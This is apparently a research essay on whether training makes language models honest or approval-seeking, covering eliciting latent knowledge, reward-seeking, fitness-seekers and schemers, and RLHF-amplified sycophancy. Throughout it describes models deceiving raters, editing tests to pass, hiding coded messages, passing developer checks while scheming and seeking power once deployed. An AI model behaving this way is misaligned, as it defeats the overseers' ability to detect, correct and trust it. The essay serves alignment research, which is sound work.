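Evan Hubinger, in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), first considered whether answering honestly is more complex than predicting people. A world model that contains people must also contain a lot of information about language, because those people talk. An honest head could reuse that information and might then be no more complex than a head that predicts people. Hubinger thought this very plausible, but described two cases in which it fails. If the world model simulates people neuron by neuron, there may be no easy way to extract the meanings of words from it. If it represents people's use of language together with their biases, an honest head that reuses this representation will also reproduce their mistakes.

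The repair had worse problems. Requiring two heads to agree determines some of a model's bits, so they don't have to be specified separately, and a rival model can use the same method for other purposes. For instance, a model could replace the honest head with a check that its world model correctly predicts one part of each training input from another. That check would determine most of the world model, including how people use language. Requiring agreement with an honest head would then save almost no further bits, so the full complexity of answering honestly would count against it again.

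Hubinger tried to block this by requiring the heads to agree on all possible inputs, so that the condition carried no information about the dataset. But people can't correctly answer every possible question, so the test has to make an exception for questions that the simulated person wouldn't understand. The easiest way to pass is then to fill in a person who understands nothing. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and regarded it as basically fatal to the revised version, as the earlier problem was to Christiano's original. He thought it might still be possible to get around both problems.

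### Eliciting latent knowledge

By the end of the year ARC had restated the problem more generally. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out the actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the swap or the tampering somewhere to forecast the picture correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows in such cases.

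The developers add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions, and train it on cases simple enough for people to judge. Training might produce a direct translator, which maps the predictor's internal variables to human concepts and reports that the diamond is gone. It might instead produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that the diamond is safe. These correspond to the intended and instrumental policies, respectively.

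Much of the report describes attempts to make training favour the translator. One is to collect better data, but this has the same problem Christiano had found with careful labellers. Someone could operate the vault, try to fool an observer and then label the result truthfully, or AI assistants could do science and teach people what they find. In either case, the reporter can match the labels by simulating a better-informed person, and it will then miss tricks that depend on knowledge no person has.

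The argument about penalising complexity differs from Christiano's earlier one. If the reporter has to build its own model of a person, the penalty favours honesty as long as the predictor is small, because the human simulator needs a complete account of how people reason, while the translator needs only a rule for each concept. Translation becomes more complex than simulation when the predictor is large and represents the world very differently from people. ARC calls this difference an ontology mismatch (an ontology is the set of categories in which someone describes the world).

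Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three rules, provides an exact example. The imagined people see only the number of live cells in each large block, and from these counts they infer objects, such as a pattern of five cells that moves diagonally. The predictor tracks every cell. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the objects. A human simulator stores how the objects behave, so its length can grow more slowly. For big enough objects, the simulator may be shorter, even though nobody disagrees about what the objects are.

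Christiano and colleagues expected real mismatches to be messier, with much of a model's thinking in forms that people wouldn't recognise as concepts. They also no longer relied on the reporter borrowing the predictor's knowledge of people, because even if developers prevented that, the reporter could learn to simulate people by itself, and this could still be simpler than translating.

Penalising computation time gives the translator a different advantage. The predictor has already worked out what happens, so the translator can look up the result, whereas the simulator has to reason through the evidence as a person would. A related idea, penalising reporters that wait for the final predicted video, can instead favour predicting what people will believe. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera before deciding whether the theft is safe to attempt. At that point the predictor may already have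 computed that people will believe the diamond is there, but not yet whether it will be. A reporter penalised for waiting does best to answer "yes" immediately. The authors thought a cleverly designed dataset might still make honesty the faster policy, but left this open.

ARC rejects a training method if it can describe any coherent way a model could work that would make the method fail, even an unlikely one. A counterexample therefore shows only that the method doesn't guarantee honesty, not that real training would produce a human simulator. Christiano estimated a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

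### Proposals from outside

Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited proposals from the public. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The prizewinning proposals survived the counterexamples listed up to that point, but ARC had a further counterexample for each main family of proposals.

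The most common idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help another AI with some task, on the theory that true information is more useful than a guess at what people believe. ARC answered that a reporter could hide a code in its answers. It might use its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon, to pass on whatever the other AI needed.

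Another proposal, similar to the view that early lessons persist, is to start with a predictor simple enough that honest translation is the easiest policy, then improve it in small steps and adapt the reporter each time. Switching to human simulation would always require a fixed amount of change, while each adaptation would require only a little. ARC objected that a predictor may acquire an entirely new way of representing the world, which at first has little influence on its forecasts. An honest reporter would then need a second translation all at once, and simulating people may be simpler to add. ARC expected the resulting reporter to answer honestly about knowledge stored in the old form and predict human answers about the rest. Tests on familiar topics would not reveal this problem.

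Several entrants suggested training on labels from a series of increasingly careful judges and hoping that the model would extrapolate to the truth. The model might instead extrapolate to a judge who is somewhat better than any in the series but can still be fooled. Tagging each label with the quality of its judge doesn't obviously help, because no label comes from a perfect judge.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

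*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method close to that last suggestion. Developers train a language model under oversight of varying quality, indicate the quality to the model, and in deployment try to draw on the model's own idea of an ideal evaluator. The method relies on evidence that models often hold relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. ARC's objection still applies, because no training example shows how an ideal evaluator would judge, so the model's behaviour in deployment depends on how it generalises.

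Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an answer as honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable, and they assume that an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. They call an agent "robustly capable" if it earns the highest possible reward however circumstances change. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent gives the evaluator's answers in place of its own. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce one that does this.

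Friedl and colleagues illustrate the flawless case with an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct. An engineer labels every training example correctly, but the agent must later judge code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. They assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the difficulty doesn't depend on an ontology mismatch.

However, the theorems do not settle Christiano's comparison. The result for flawless training covers only methods that do not favour any agent over equally capable ones, and it shows that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. The dispute is over which policy a method selects when it favours short or fast ones. The guarantee for flawed training is stronger, but it applies to agents that reach the maximum reward, and real training usually stops short of that.

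Some experimental evidence suggests that training can favour honesty. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) found that training language models to admit their errors made them more honest in settings very different from the training examples, including when questioned about hidden objectives. A model that gave the answer an uninformed questioner would expect wouldn't confess to a hidden objective. But the objectives in these tests were written in the model's prompt, so reporting them required almost no translation, which is the part Christiano expected to be complicated. The paper notes that the results might differ for objectives acquired through training, since a model could pursue one without being able to put it into words.

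### What the bit counts depend on

Nobody has measured how many bits it takes to specify either policy in a real network, and Christiano offered his figures only to make the reasoning concrete. The size of the gap depends mostly on how closely a model's concepts resemble human ones. Suppose, to use invented figures again, that ordinary questions involve 1,000 concepts and that a model has a million internal features. Picking out one feature takes about 20 bits, so a translation that matches each concept to a single feature takes about 20,000 bits. If each concept corresponds to a combination of 50 features, the translation takes about a million bits. But if the model has already linked words to features to predict what people say, an honest policy might only need to point to that link. The gap could then be just a few bits, much as Carlsmith argues for goals in general, and a few corrected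 labels would outweigh it.

Christiano and colleagues left open which case is realistic. They thought it possible that large language models mostly think in human concepts, but also possible that some of their thinking is quite alien and will become more so as the models improve.

Real training also doesn't select policies by counting bits. A reader of the two-head proposal objected that spending bits makes sense for choosing one program from a list, but not for the small steps of gradient descent. Christiano's version for neural networks measured how far the weights had moved from their starting point, and Hubinger doubted that actual networks prefer simplicity in the way this measure implies. It is also unclear which policy the starting point favours. A pretrained language model already predicts what people write, which seems to bring it close to the instrumental policy, but it has also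 learned to predict experts, and imitating an expert on a question the rater gets wrong gives the honest answer. To become a human simulator in Christiano's sense, the model would have to learn to predict the particular group of labellers rating it.

### From honest answers to human values

Even if training did favour honesty, an honest model would still need a goal to guide its choice among true answers. A commenter on Hubinger's analysis pointed out that "How should I go about designing a chair?" has many true answers, unlike "How many chairs are in this room?", which has only one. Choosing among them requires a view of what the questioner cares about, and training on labels that people are sure of may teach a model little about that. Christiano suggested that models could debate which answer is better, with an honest model settling the factual points. Hubinger expected that a model that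 had really learned to answer narrow questions honestly could be useful on broader ones.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* contains a rough plan for using honest answers to give an AI a goal worth pursuing. The plan needs truthful answers only to mundane questions, such as whether a person in a predicted future is really safe or is an actor hired to look happy. A person uses these answers to choose which possible version of themselves, a day from now, they would most trust to make decisions. That future self chooses a successor in the same way, and so on through a long chain. The AI then picks the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would approve. In the meantime, it keeps people safe and preserves their options. Developers would not have to write down human values in advance, because the people in the chain would have time to work them out.

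Besides honesty, the plan assumes that people are basically reasonable, that it is fairly easy to keep them safe while the AI competes for resources, and that the AI can predict at least roughly what later people in the chain would want. Manipulation is a particular difficulty because honest answers to ordinary questions wouldn't reveal it. For example, an advertisement designed by a brilliant paperclip enthusiast might lead someone, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips, even though nothing looked wrong on any single day. The plan's tentative solution is to compare many futures that look equally good beforehand and distrust a conclusion that appears in only one of them.

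The final judgment in this plan is a form of approval, though it comes from people who have had far longer to think than any rater. Developers would still have to train a model to act on that judgment, and the authors acknowledge that such a model could score well throughout training and then seek power once deployed.

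## Reasons to expect some other goal, or no single goal

Cotra and Christiano both compare a model that does what its raters intend with one that does whatever scores well, but training may produce neither. Reward can strengthen a model's habits without becoming the model's goal, and approval is only one of many goals that would lead a capable model to score well.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

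In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning probably won't produce models that want reward above all else. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't thinking about the button when it acted, the press can't strengthen thoughts about the button.

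The robot may later work out what the button does and consider pressing it. But by then it cares about tidying, and it can predict that pressing the button would lead it to press buttons instead of tidying. Turner thinks most people avoid short cuts to pleasure for a similar reason. Someone who cares about dogs, for example, doesn't want to stop caring about them.

Training selects models for high reward, but that doesn't mean the selected models must want reward. Turner, like Cotra, points to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants without making that their main goal. Selection for reward is also selection for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly as seeking reward. Some algorithms provably converge on the behaviour with the highest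 reward, but the proofs assume the agent tries every action, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

Turner's is a good argument against treating reward as a model's goal by definition, but it is weaker against Cotra's argument from rater mistakes. When a false answer gets more reward, training strengthens whatever produced it, which may include predicting what the rater believes. Unlike Turner's robot, which could do its job without taking the person at the button into account, a chatbot can hardly write a useful answer without considering its reader. So by Turner's reasoning, a chatbot may acquire the goal of winning people's approval more easily than the goal of increasing a reward number in a computer.

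Turner left two questions open in 2022. The first was whether training on varied tasks, such as mazes and sonnets, might reinforce thoughts about reward on every task, while each narrower skill is reinforced only on the tasks that use it. The second was what happens when the model starts out as a pretrained language model. In a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), he withdrew one of his arguments because language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. He had thought reward-seeking would need to take hold early in training, before a model had that concept. He now considers the pursuit of reward for its own sake more likely than he did, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

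The follow-up also separates two behaviours that people call reward hacking. A model that writes the expected test answers into its code has found an unintended solution to the task, while one that overwrites its reward function is pursuing the reward signal itself. Turner says nearly all observed cases are unintended solutions. When Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards changing its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

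One commenter accepted this but thought that models like OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what the grader rewards than to what people meant, since tampering with the test code can count as solving it. Turner wrote that nobody knew how to test reliably why a model had acted as it did. OpenAI has since described a test in which a model's beliefs about its grader conflict with its beliefs about what its user or developer prefers.

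### Tracing which motives survive

Turner's argument concerns what a single reward strengthens. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris consider which motives would be left after a great many rewards. Their basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the model that affects what it does. One rough way to measure a pattern's influence in a given context is

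influence = KL(model without the pattern ‖ model with it)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a measure of how much the two versions' probabilities for each action differ. Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence.

A motivation is a pattern that favours actions expected to bring about some result X. This definition is broad enough to include wanting every opening bracket in a program to have a closing one, and a model can have thousands of such motivations without any overall goal.

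To predict which motivations training will select, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Their example is the coding model described earlier. In simplified form, the main line of the graph runs:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power → long-term results

Training strengthens the patterns that produced reward, so reward leads to influence in deployment. To judge how well a motivation does, one places its goal on the graph and asks whether a model that pursued that goal competently would also increase its own influence.

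Whether training strengthens a goal can depend on what the model is able to do. Suppose a model's goal is a high reward figure in the company's log files, which record the reward but have no effect on training. If the model's best way to raise that figure is to pass more tests, the real reward rises too, and training strengthens the goal. If the model can edit the log directly, the real reward stays the same, and training doesn't strengthen the goal.

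### Fitness-seekers, schemers and mixtures

Three families of motivation do about equally well on this graph. **Fitness-seekers** want influence in deployment, or something that closely causes it, such as reward. **Schemers** want an outcome that influence can help bring about, such as a world with more paperclips, so they seek influence as a means to it. The third family is **mixtures of narrower motives**, which Mallen and Shlegeris call kludges. For example, a model might want both to pass the tests and to write what the reward model scores highly, and with the right weights on those motives it would earn the maximum reward.

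Fitness-seekers, schemers and mixtures would all behave in much the same way during training. In deployment, Mallen and Shlegeris expect fitness-seekers to keep doing whatever the local pressures reward, which makes them in one sense easier to control, and schemers to try to gain power, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal. Mixtures are the hardest to predict, because some would behave much as they did in training and others might contain goals that favour taking over.

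Approval-seeking could belong to the first family or the third. If human judgment determines the whole reward, a model that seeks approval is a fitness-seeker. If much of the reward comes from automated tests, approval-seeking explains only part of the model's success, and it may survive as one motive among several. Such a model might try to please people in conversation but not when it writes code. Anthropic researchers have produced a similar model, which is motivated to reward hack in coding tasks but behaves well in chat.

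The main argument against mixtures is that they do badly on unfamiliar tasks. Whenever a model meets a task for which it has no suitable habit, but can work out what would score well, training strengthens the general motive that led it to do so. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way language models learn general patterns instead of memorising their training text. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, in which case one motive for each could be enough.

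### What favours one motive over another

When several motives fit training about equally well, other influences decide between them. Mallen and Shlegeris call these influences implicit priors and compare the process to Bayesian inference, in which evidence changes the starting odds. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, the intended motive is 50 times as likely as reward-seeking to guide a model. If selection multiplies the relative odds of reward-seeking by ten, the intended motive is still five times as likely, but if selection multiplies them by 500, reward-seeking becomes ten times as likely. So even if reward-seeking always earns more reward, the outcome depends on how much the developers train the model. The comparison with Bayesian inference isn't exact, because enough training overrides some priors but not others.

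Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, since one goal that covers every context could take fewer parameters than a collection of narrow ones. Speed favours narrow habits, because a habit tied to one kind of task needs little reasoning, while a fitness-seeker has to work out what will be selected and a schemer must also work out why being selected serves its purpose. The speed penalty for a general goal may be small, though, because a fitness-seeker or schemer can rely on habits most of the time.

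A scheming motive might also turn into a simpler one during training. A schemer seeks reward while doing so serves its long-term goal, and plans to stop when it doesn't. If it never has reason to stop during training, it never uses the second part of this reasoning and may lose it, which would leave a model that just seeks reward.

Pretraining supplies the strategies a model tries first. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) illustrates a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it explores at the start. This could favor the intended motive, because pretraining data includes a great deal about helpful people and developers can make the role they want very prominent before reinforcement learning begins.

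### How many goals would lead to scheming

Carlsmith thinks that careless human feedback would by default teach advanced models to appear more aligned than they are, and he finds it plausible that they would play the training game. He is mainly interested in whether they would do so because they value reward or because they want power later.

A reward-seeker and a schemer both need situational awareness, but a schemer must also care about what happens after the episode ends and believe that earning reward now will help it or other AIs gain power. Carlsmith doubts that the last condition will reliably hold, because training keeps changing a model even while it performs well, and the goal it was protecting may not survive. Also, before a model has situational awareness, training penalises long-term goals whenever they lead the model to give up reward. He puts the probability of scheming at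 about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model of somewhat more than human ability, trained by standard methods.

This figure isn't lower mainly because many different goals would give a model a reason to play along in training. The model might want to prove theorems for a thousand years, for example, or to fill a desert with statues. A model that values the assigned task or reward for its own sake must have a fairly specific goal. In the strict form of this counting argument, more of the possible high-scoring models are schemers than not, so training will probably produce one. Carlsmith prefers a hazier form, in which the many routes to scheming are a reason to take the possibility seriously.

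If the strict form of the argument were sound, it would count equally against approval-seeking and the intended goal, since both are specific. It gives no reason to think either is an easier target for training than the other.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums. A network trained on 992 of these problems could give any answer at all to the others, so the number of functions that fit the training data is

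19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

which has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get nearly every new problem wrong. Yet networks trained on the 992 examples do generalise to new ones, and wider networks usually generalise better, although they can represent more of the bad functions.

Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on everything else. These networks scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%, while ordinary training reached 98.5%. Many of the bad networks had weights close to those found by ordinary training, so the bad solutions were within its reach.

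Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, any event gets a probability of one half if the options are that it happens or doesn't.

They are right about the strict argument, since training clearly doesn't select at random from everything that fits the training data. But their evidence is weaker on which goal training will produce. A network that can't add will fail the next addition problem, whereas a schemer, an approval-seeker and an honest model may all pass the next ordinary test, so good performance on new problems of a familiar type doesn't distinguish between them. Trained models also don't always generalise as people would; in Cotra's thneeb example, they favour colour over shape.

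They also offer direct reasons to doubt scheming. It seems to require long chains of reasoning, which are hard to fit into a network that behaves like a collection of shallower networks, and it requires a sharp change of behaviour in response to a subtle cue, which networks tend not to learn. The first reason is weaker now that models routinely write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Carlsmith relies on a related guess, that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs any advantage of its simpler goal.

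### If there is no underlying goal

Belrose and Pope also reject an assumption behind counting goals, that a model stores its goal separately from the machinery for achieving it. This separation would be inefficient, because the machinery would have to retain knowledge useful only for other goals. They expect a trained model to be a collection of habits that different situations activate. On their view, people may describe the model as pursuing a goal if that summarises its behaviour well, but there is no further fact about what its goal really is.

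Belrose and Pope give the example of a hospital system that asks a language model for many operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. As the number of candidate plans grows, they expect the system to pick something dull, such as having the staff clean the operating theatre again and again, rather than a scheme to blackmail the management into cancelling all surgery. The classifier learned from past records to associate certain features with safety, and the highest-scoring plan would have the most of those features.

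On this view, to ask whether a model wants approval is to ask how it behaves across many situations. Belrose and Pope suggest answering that by looking at the behaviour in the training data. If the reinforced outputs include ones that tell people what they already believe, this method predicts flattery, whether or not the model has an inner goal.

### When general motives take over

The formula given earlier from *Physics of RL* covers a single task. The essay then considers many tasks at once, where practice on one carries over to others. Suppose, for illustration, that N tasks are all equally similar and that a fraction c of each improvement carries over to every other task. A model then improves 1 + (N − 1)c times as fast as it would with one task. If c is 0.1 for reasoning about reward and 0.01 for ordinary skill, the two factors are 1.9 and 1.09 with ten tasks, but about 101 and 11 with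 1,000 tasks.

A tendency to reason about reward can start out very rare and still become dominant if training is varied enough. In the essay's simulations, each tenfold drop in the tendency's starting probability multiplies the number of tasks needed by roughly the same factor. This result holds if reward-seeking has an advantage in skill on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skill does.

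The essay describes these assumptions as strong and partly unrealistic. One, for example, is that getting better at a task in the ordinary way never helps a model that is reasoning about reward. Nobody has yet measured the quantities in a real training run, and the essay proposes starting with small, purpose-built experiments.

The model is also limited because it compares reward-seeking only with narrow skills. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic carries over to many tasks without being a form of reward-seeking, and the same could be true of a habit of working out what the user wants and doing it. Varied training therefore favours general motives over narrow ones, but it favours reward-seeking over an equally general intended motive only if reward-seeking earns more reward, which again depends on how often graders make mistakes.

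### Other targets close to reward

A general motive tied to selection needn't aim at reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several alternatives that are about as simple and fit training about as well. A model might want reward for the whole episode, or it might care only about the return on its current action. Return is the sum of the rewards that follow an action,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

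where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action in the episode has the same return, and the two motives lead to identical behaviour. A model might also want to be the one that gets deployed, whatever reward it earns along the way.

These motives carry different risks. A model that cares about a whole episode could have a reason to seize control if it thinks the episode lasts for months. A model that cares only about its current action could hardly take over in one step, and its separate actions might not cooperate. Redwood finds this only somewhat reassuring, because whichever actions gained control of the reward could easily reward the ones that had helped.

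The motives also differ in how easily developers can detect them. In an "honest test", developers truthfully offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless in an isolated setting. A model that wants reward for the episode should accept if it believes the offer, even though it knows developers may retrain it afterwards, while a model that wants to be deployed should refuse. If developers keep retraining models that fail the test, they may end up with a motive that is harder to detect.

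Redwood also mentions a model that wants, above all, for things to look good to its developers, so that they never notice anything they would want to fix. Of all these motives, this is the closest to approval-seeking as Cotra describes it, and Redwood considers it highly natural and hard to detect. Such a model would have a strong reason to refuse the bait in an honest test, since accepting would look bad, so passing these tests doesn't rule out approval-seeking.

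### How the intended motive might survive

Mallen and Shlegeris agree with Cotra that the intended motive usually gets less reward than its rivals, but think this might not be decisive. A few minor unintended motives could make up most of the missing reward while the intended one guides nearly all other behaviour. Training may also end before the higher-reward behaviour appears, especially if early punishments have made the model less likely to try it.

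Developers also choose which models to release, and they can base that choice on evidence kept out of training, such as unseen tests or an examination of the model's internals. This makes a plain reward-seeker less likely to be released, because the behaviour that earns reward in training may count against it later. Models with the intended motive benefit only if the checks can distinguish a good model from one that is trying to pass them. Schemers want to be deployed and will try to pass, but they may reveal themselves if they can't tell a test from a real opportunity.

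Training might also change a model's beliefs while leaving its goals intact. Suppose a faulty test requires a program to return the wrong answer, and a model that wants to do what its developers intend loses reward by writing correct code. Training could make the model want to pass tests no matter what, or it could make the model believe that the developers want this test passed despite its error. In an extreme case that Redwood describes, a model thinks of itself as a helpful assistant but has come to believe that users want whatever earns reward. It would behave much like a reward-seeker, but might improve if someone convinced it that the user wanted something else. An approval-seeker might improve too, if it thought that person's opinion counted, so a change of behaviour wouldn't always show which kind of model it was.

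### Following instructions as a smaller target

In older discussions, the intended goal was often to serve people's best long-term interests. Mallen and Shlegeris note that developers today more often want a model that does what it is told in each context. Approval-seeking has less of an advantage over this narrower goal, though how much less depends on what "easier" means.

A model that pursued human values as a whole would need some account of them, whereas a model that follows instructions gets much of its goal from the prompt and mainly needs to understand what the person meant. An approval-seeker needs to understand that too, and must also predict what the person will notice. For ordinary requests, seeking approval should therefore save few bits, if any, over following instructions. The exception is a request for information that the person can't check. Honestly obeying "Tell me whether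 the diamond is still there" may still require the translation that worried Christiano.

The model's starting point probably also favours following instructions. Developers commonly train a model to imitate good responses before they begin reinforcement learning, so it already follows instructions by then. Turner says the alignment result he is most thankful for is that this kind of training generalises a long way.

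A model can still earn more reward by satisfying the grader than by trying to do what the user asked. If a user asks a model to repair a program and the grader checks only whether the tests pass, a model that quietly edits the tests scores as well as one that repairs the program, and better than one that tries and fails. Developers can close this gap by improving the grader, or by changing the instruction to permit what the grader rewards, which is known as inoculation prompting. Changing the instruction is much harder when the goal is human values as a whole, because no one can rewrite those values to match a test.

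In one respect, the goal of helping people fits training better than the goal of following instructions. Mallen and Shlegeris observe that a model wanting its later conduct to be good for people would have the same reason as a schemer to earn high reward now, so that it gets deployed. A model that only follows instructions has no such reason, and it loses reward whenever the grader rewards disobedience. But Cotra points out that a model that wanted to help people might also have to play the training game, and its developers would then struggle to tell it apart from a schemer that wanted something else.

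## How rater bias produces sycophancy: a formal model and preference data

Cotra's argument starts from raters who sometimes reward a false answer, but it doesn't show how much a given bias changes a model's behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) calculate this for one bias, a preference for replies that agree with the user. They treat a model as a policy, a set of probabilities for the replies it might give to each prompt, and work out how training on biased comparisons changes those probabilities. Their calculation doesn't involve goals.

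### Agreement before and after training

The calculation concerns prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, for example by asking why so-called experts lie about climate change. A(x, y) measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly reply y endorses the belief in prompt x. The sycophancy of a policy π is its average agreement:

S(π) = E[A(x, y)]

where E is an average over the prompts and over the replies that π gives to them. Shapira and colleagues intend this to exclude ordinary mistakes, which a model makes without any hint from the user. But a model that happens to share the user's misconception would also count as agreeing, so researchers need to check how it answers when the user offers no opinion.

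For each prompt, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward model's score, π₀ is the base policy from which this stage of training starts, and KL is the measure of difference that Mallen and Shlegeris also use. This is InstructGPT's objective, except that β now divides the penalty for drifting, so a larger β means stronger pressure towards high scores. The policy that maximises this quantity is

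π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(βr(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of exp(βr) over the base policy's replies and makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised form, training invents no new replies. It only reweights the ones that the base policy might already have given.

Theorem 1 gives the resulting change in agreement on a prompt:

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z(x)

The covariance, taken over replies from the base policy, is positive when replies that agree more tend to have larger weights. Since Z is always positive, agreement with a false belief rises exactly when this covariance is positive.

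Suppose 30% of the base policy's replies agree with a false belief. Each agreeing reply scores 1, each correcting reply scores 0.5, and β is 2. The weights are e² for agreeing replies and e for correcting ones, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.72. The odds rise from 0.43 to 1.16, which raises the rate of agreement to about 54%. The theorem gives the same answer: the covariance is 0.98 and Z is 4.12, so the rate rises by 0.98/4.12, or about 24 percentage points. If the scores are swapped, training divides the odds by e and the rate falls to about 14%.

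The increase also depends on the starting rate. If 1% of base replies agree, the same scores raise the rate to only 2.7%, and if none do, it stays at zero. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect little amplification where the base policy is very likely to give the correct answer whatever the user believes.

The same equations would describe a reward model that favoured bulleted lists. A policy could go from 30% to 54% agreement without representing its raters or having their approval as a goal. The theorem therefore supports Cotra's premise that biased feedback reinforces behaviour that exploits the bias, but it gives no reason to expect a model to look for new ways to win approval.

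### Average scores and extreme scores

When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so agreement on a prompt rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between the two averages the mean reward gap.

Under stronger pressure, a few very high scores can matter more than the average score. Suppose all agreeing replies score 1, while nine in ten correcting replies score 0 and the tenth, which explains the correction unusually well, scores 3. Corrections then average 0.3. Starting again from 30% agreement, training with β at 0.5 raises the rate to about 34%, but training with β at 2 lowers it to about 7%, because the rare excellent correction now makes up most of the replies. Stronger pressure can also increase agreement if a few flattering replies score extremely well.

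Developers can also apply a reward model without further training, by sampling N replies and returning the one with the highest score. For this method, known as best-of-N, the change in agreement is

N · Cov(A, Uᴺ⁻¹)

where U is the share of the base policy's replies that score no higher than the one in question. Only the ranking of replies matters here, not the size of the gaps. If every agreeing reply outscores every correcting one, a base rate of 30% becomes 51% with two samples and 76% with four. If the ranking is reversed, it becomes 9% and then less than 1%.

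### From raters' choices to scores

Statisticians call the reward model's formula, in which a difference in scores is the log odds of a rater's choice, the Bradley–Terry model. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can reveal a bias towards agreement, so Shapira and colleagues define the bias on a prompt as

B(x) = E[log(P / (1 − P))]

where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing reply, and the average is over such mixed pairs. If some set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data, the mean reward gap equals B(x).

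The gap of 0.5 in the example means that raters choose the agreeing reply 62% of the time, so optimisation can turn a fairly mild preference into a large change in behaviour.

Raters can choose agreement in most mixed pairs without producing a positive gap, because log odds give great weight to near-certain defeats. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies each have a 60% chance of beating a correction, and the other 10% each have a 1% chance. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log odds are slightly negative, so the reward model scores agreement lower on average.

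Real choices may also not fit any set of scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible replies in which the bias B is 0.316 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.066. They prove that this reversal can't happen if the bias is large enough compared with the reward model's error. For instance, if all the probabilities on mixed pairs are between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by two percentage points on average, a bias of 0.5 guarantees a gap of at least 0.28.

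Collecting prompts from both sides of a dispute doesn't remove this kind of bias, because raters may favour whichever side the user takes. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might do this because they like replies that are supportive and save the user embarrassment, or because they share the user's false belief. If shared beliefs are important, bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. They call this the author-coupling conjecture and don't test it.

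### What raters choose

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues looked for such a bias in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset collected by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of replies by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from them. The statistical model was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

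Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice, though not always the best. But truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win, and no single feature changed its chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. An increase from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, which, with β at 2, would raise a 30% rate of agreement to about 41%.

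Sharma and colleagues then tested 266 misconceptions. For each one, they generated thousands of replies that agreed with the user and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored these replies above brief corrections 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained the error above the false replies, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because the researchers selected the false replies for their persuasiveness, these figures show how graders respond to such replies, but are weak evidence of how often ordinary comparisons reward agreement.

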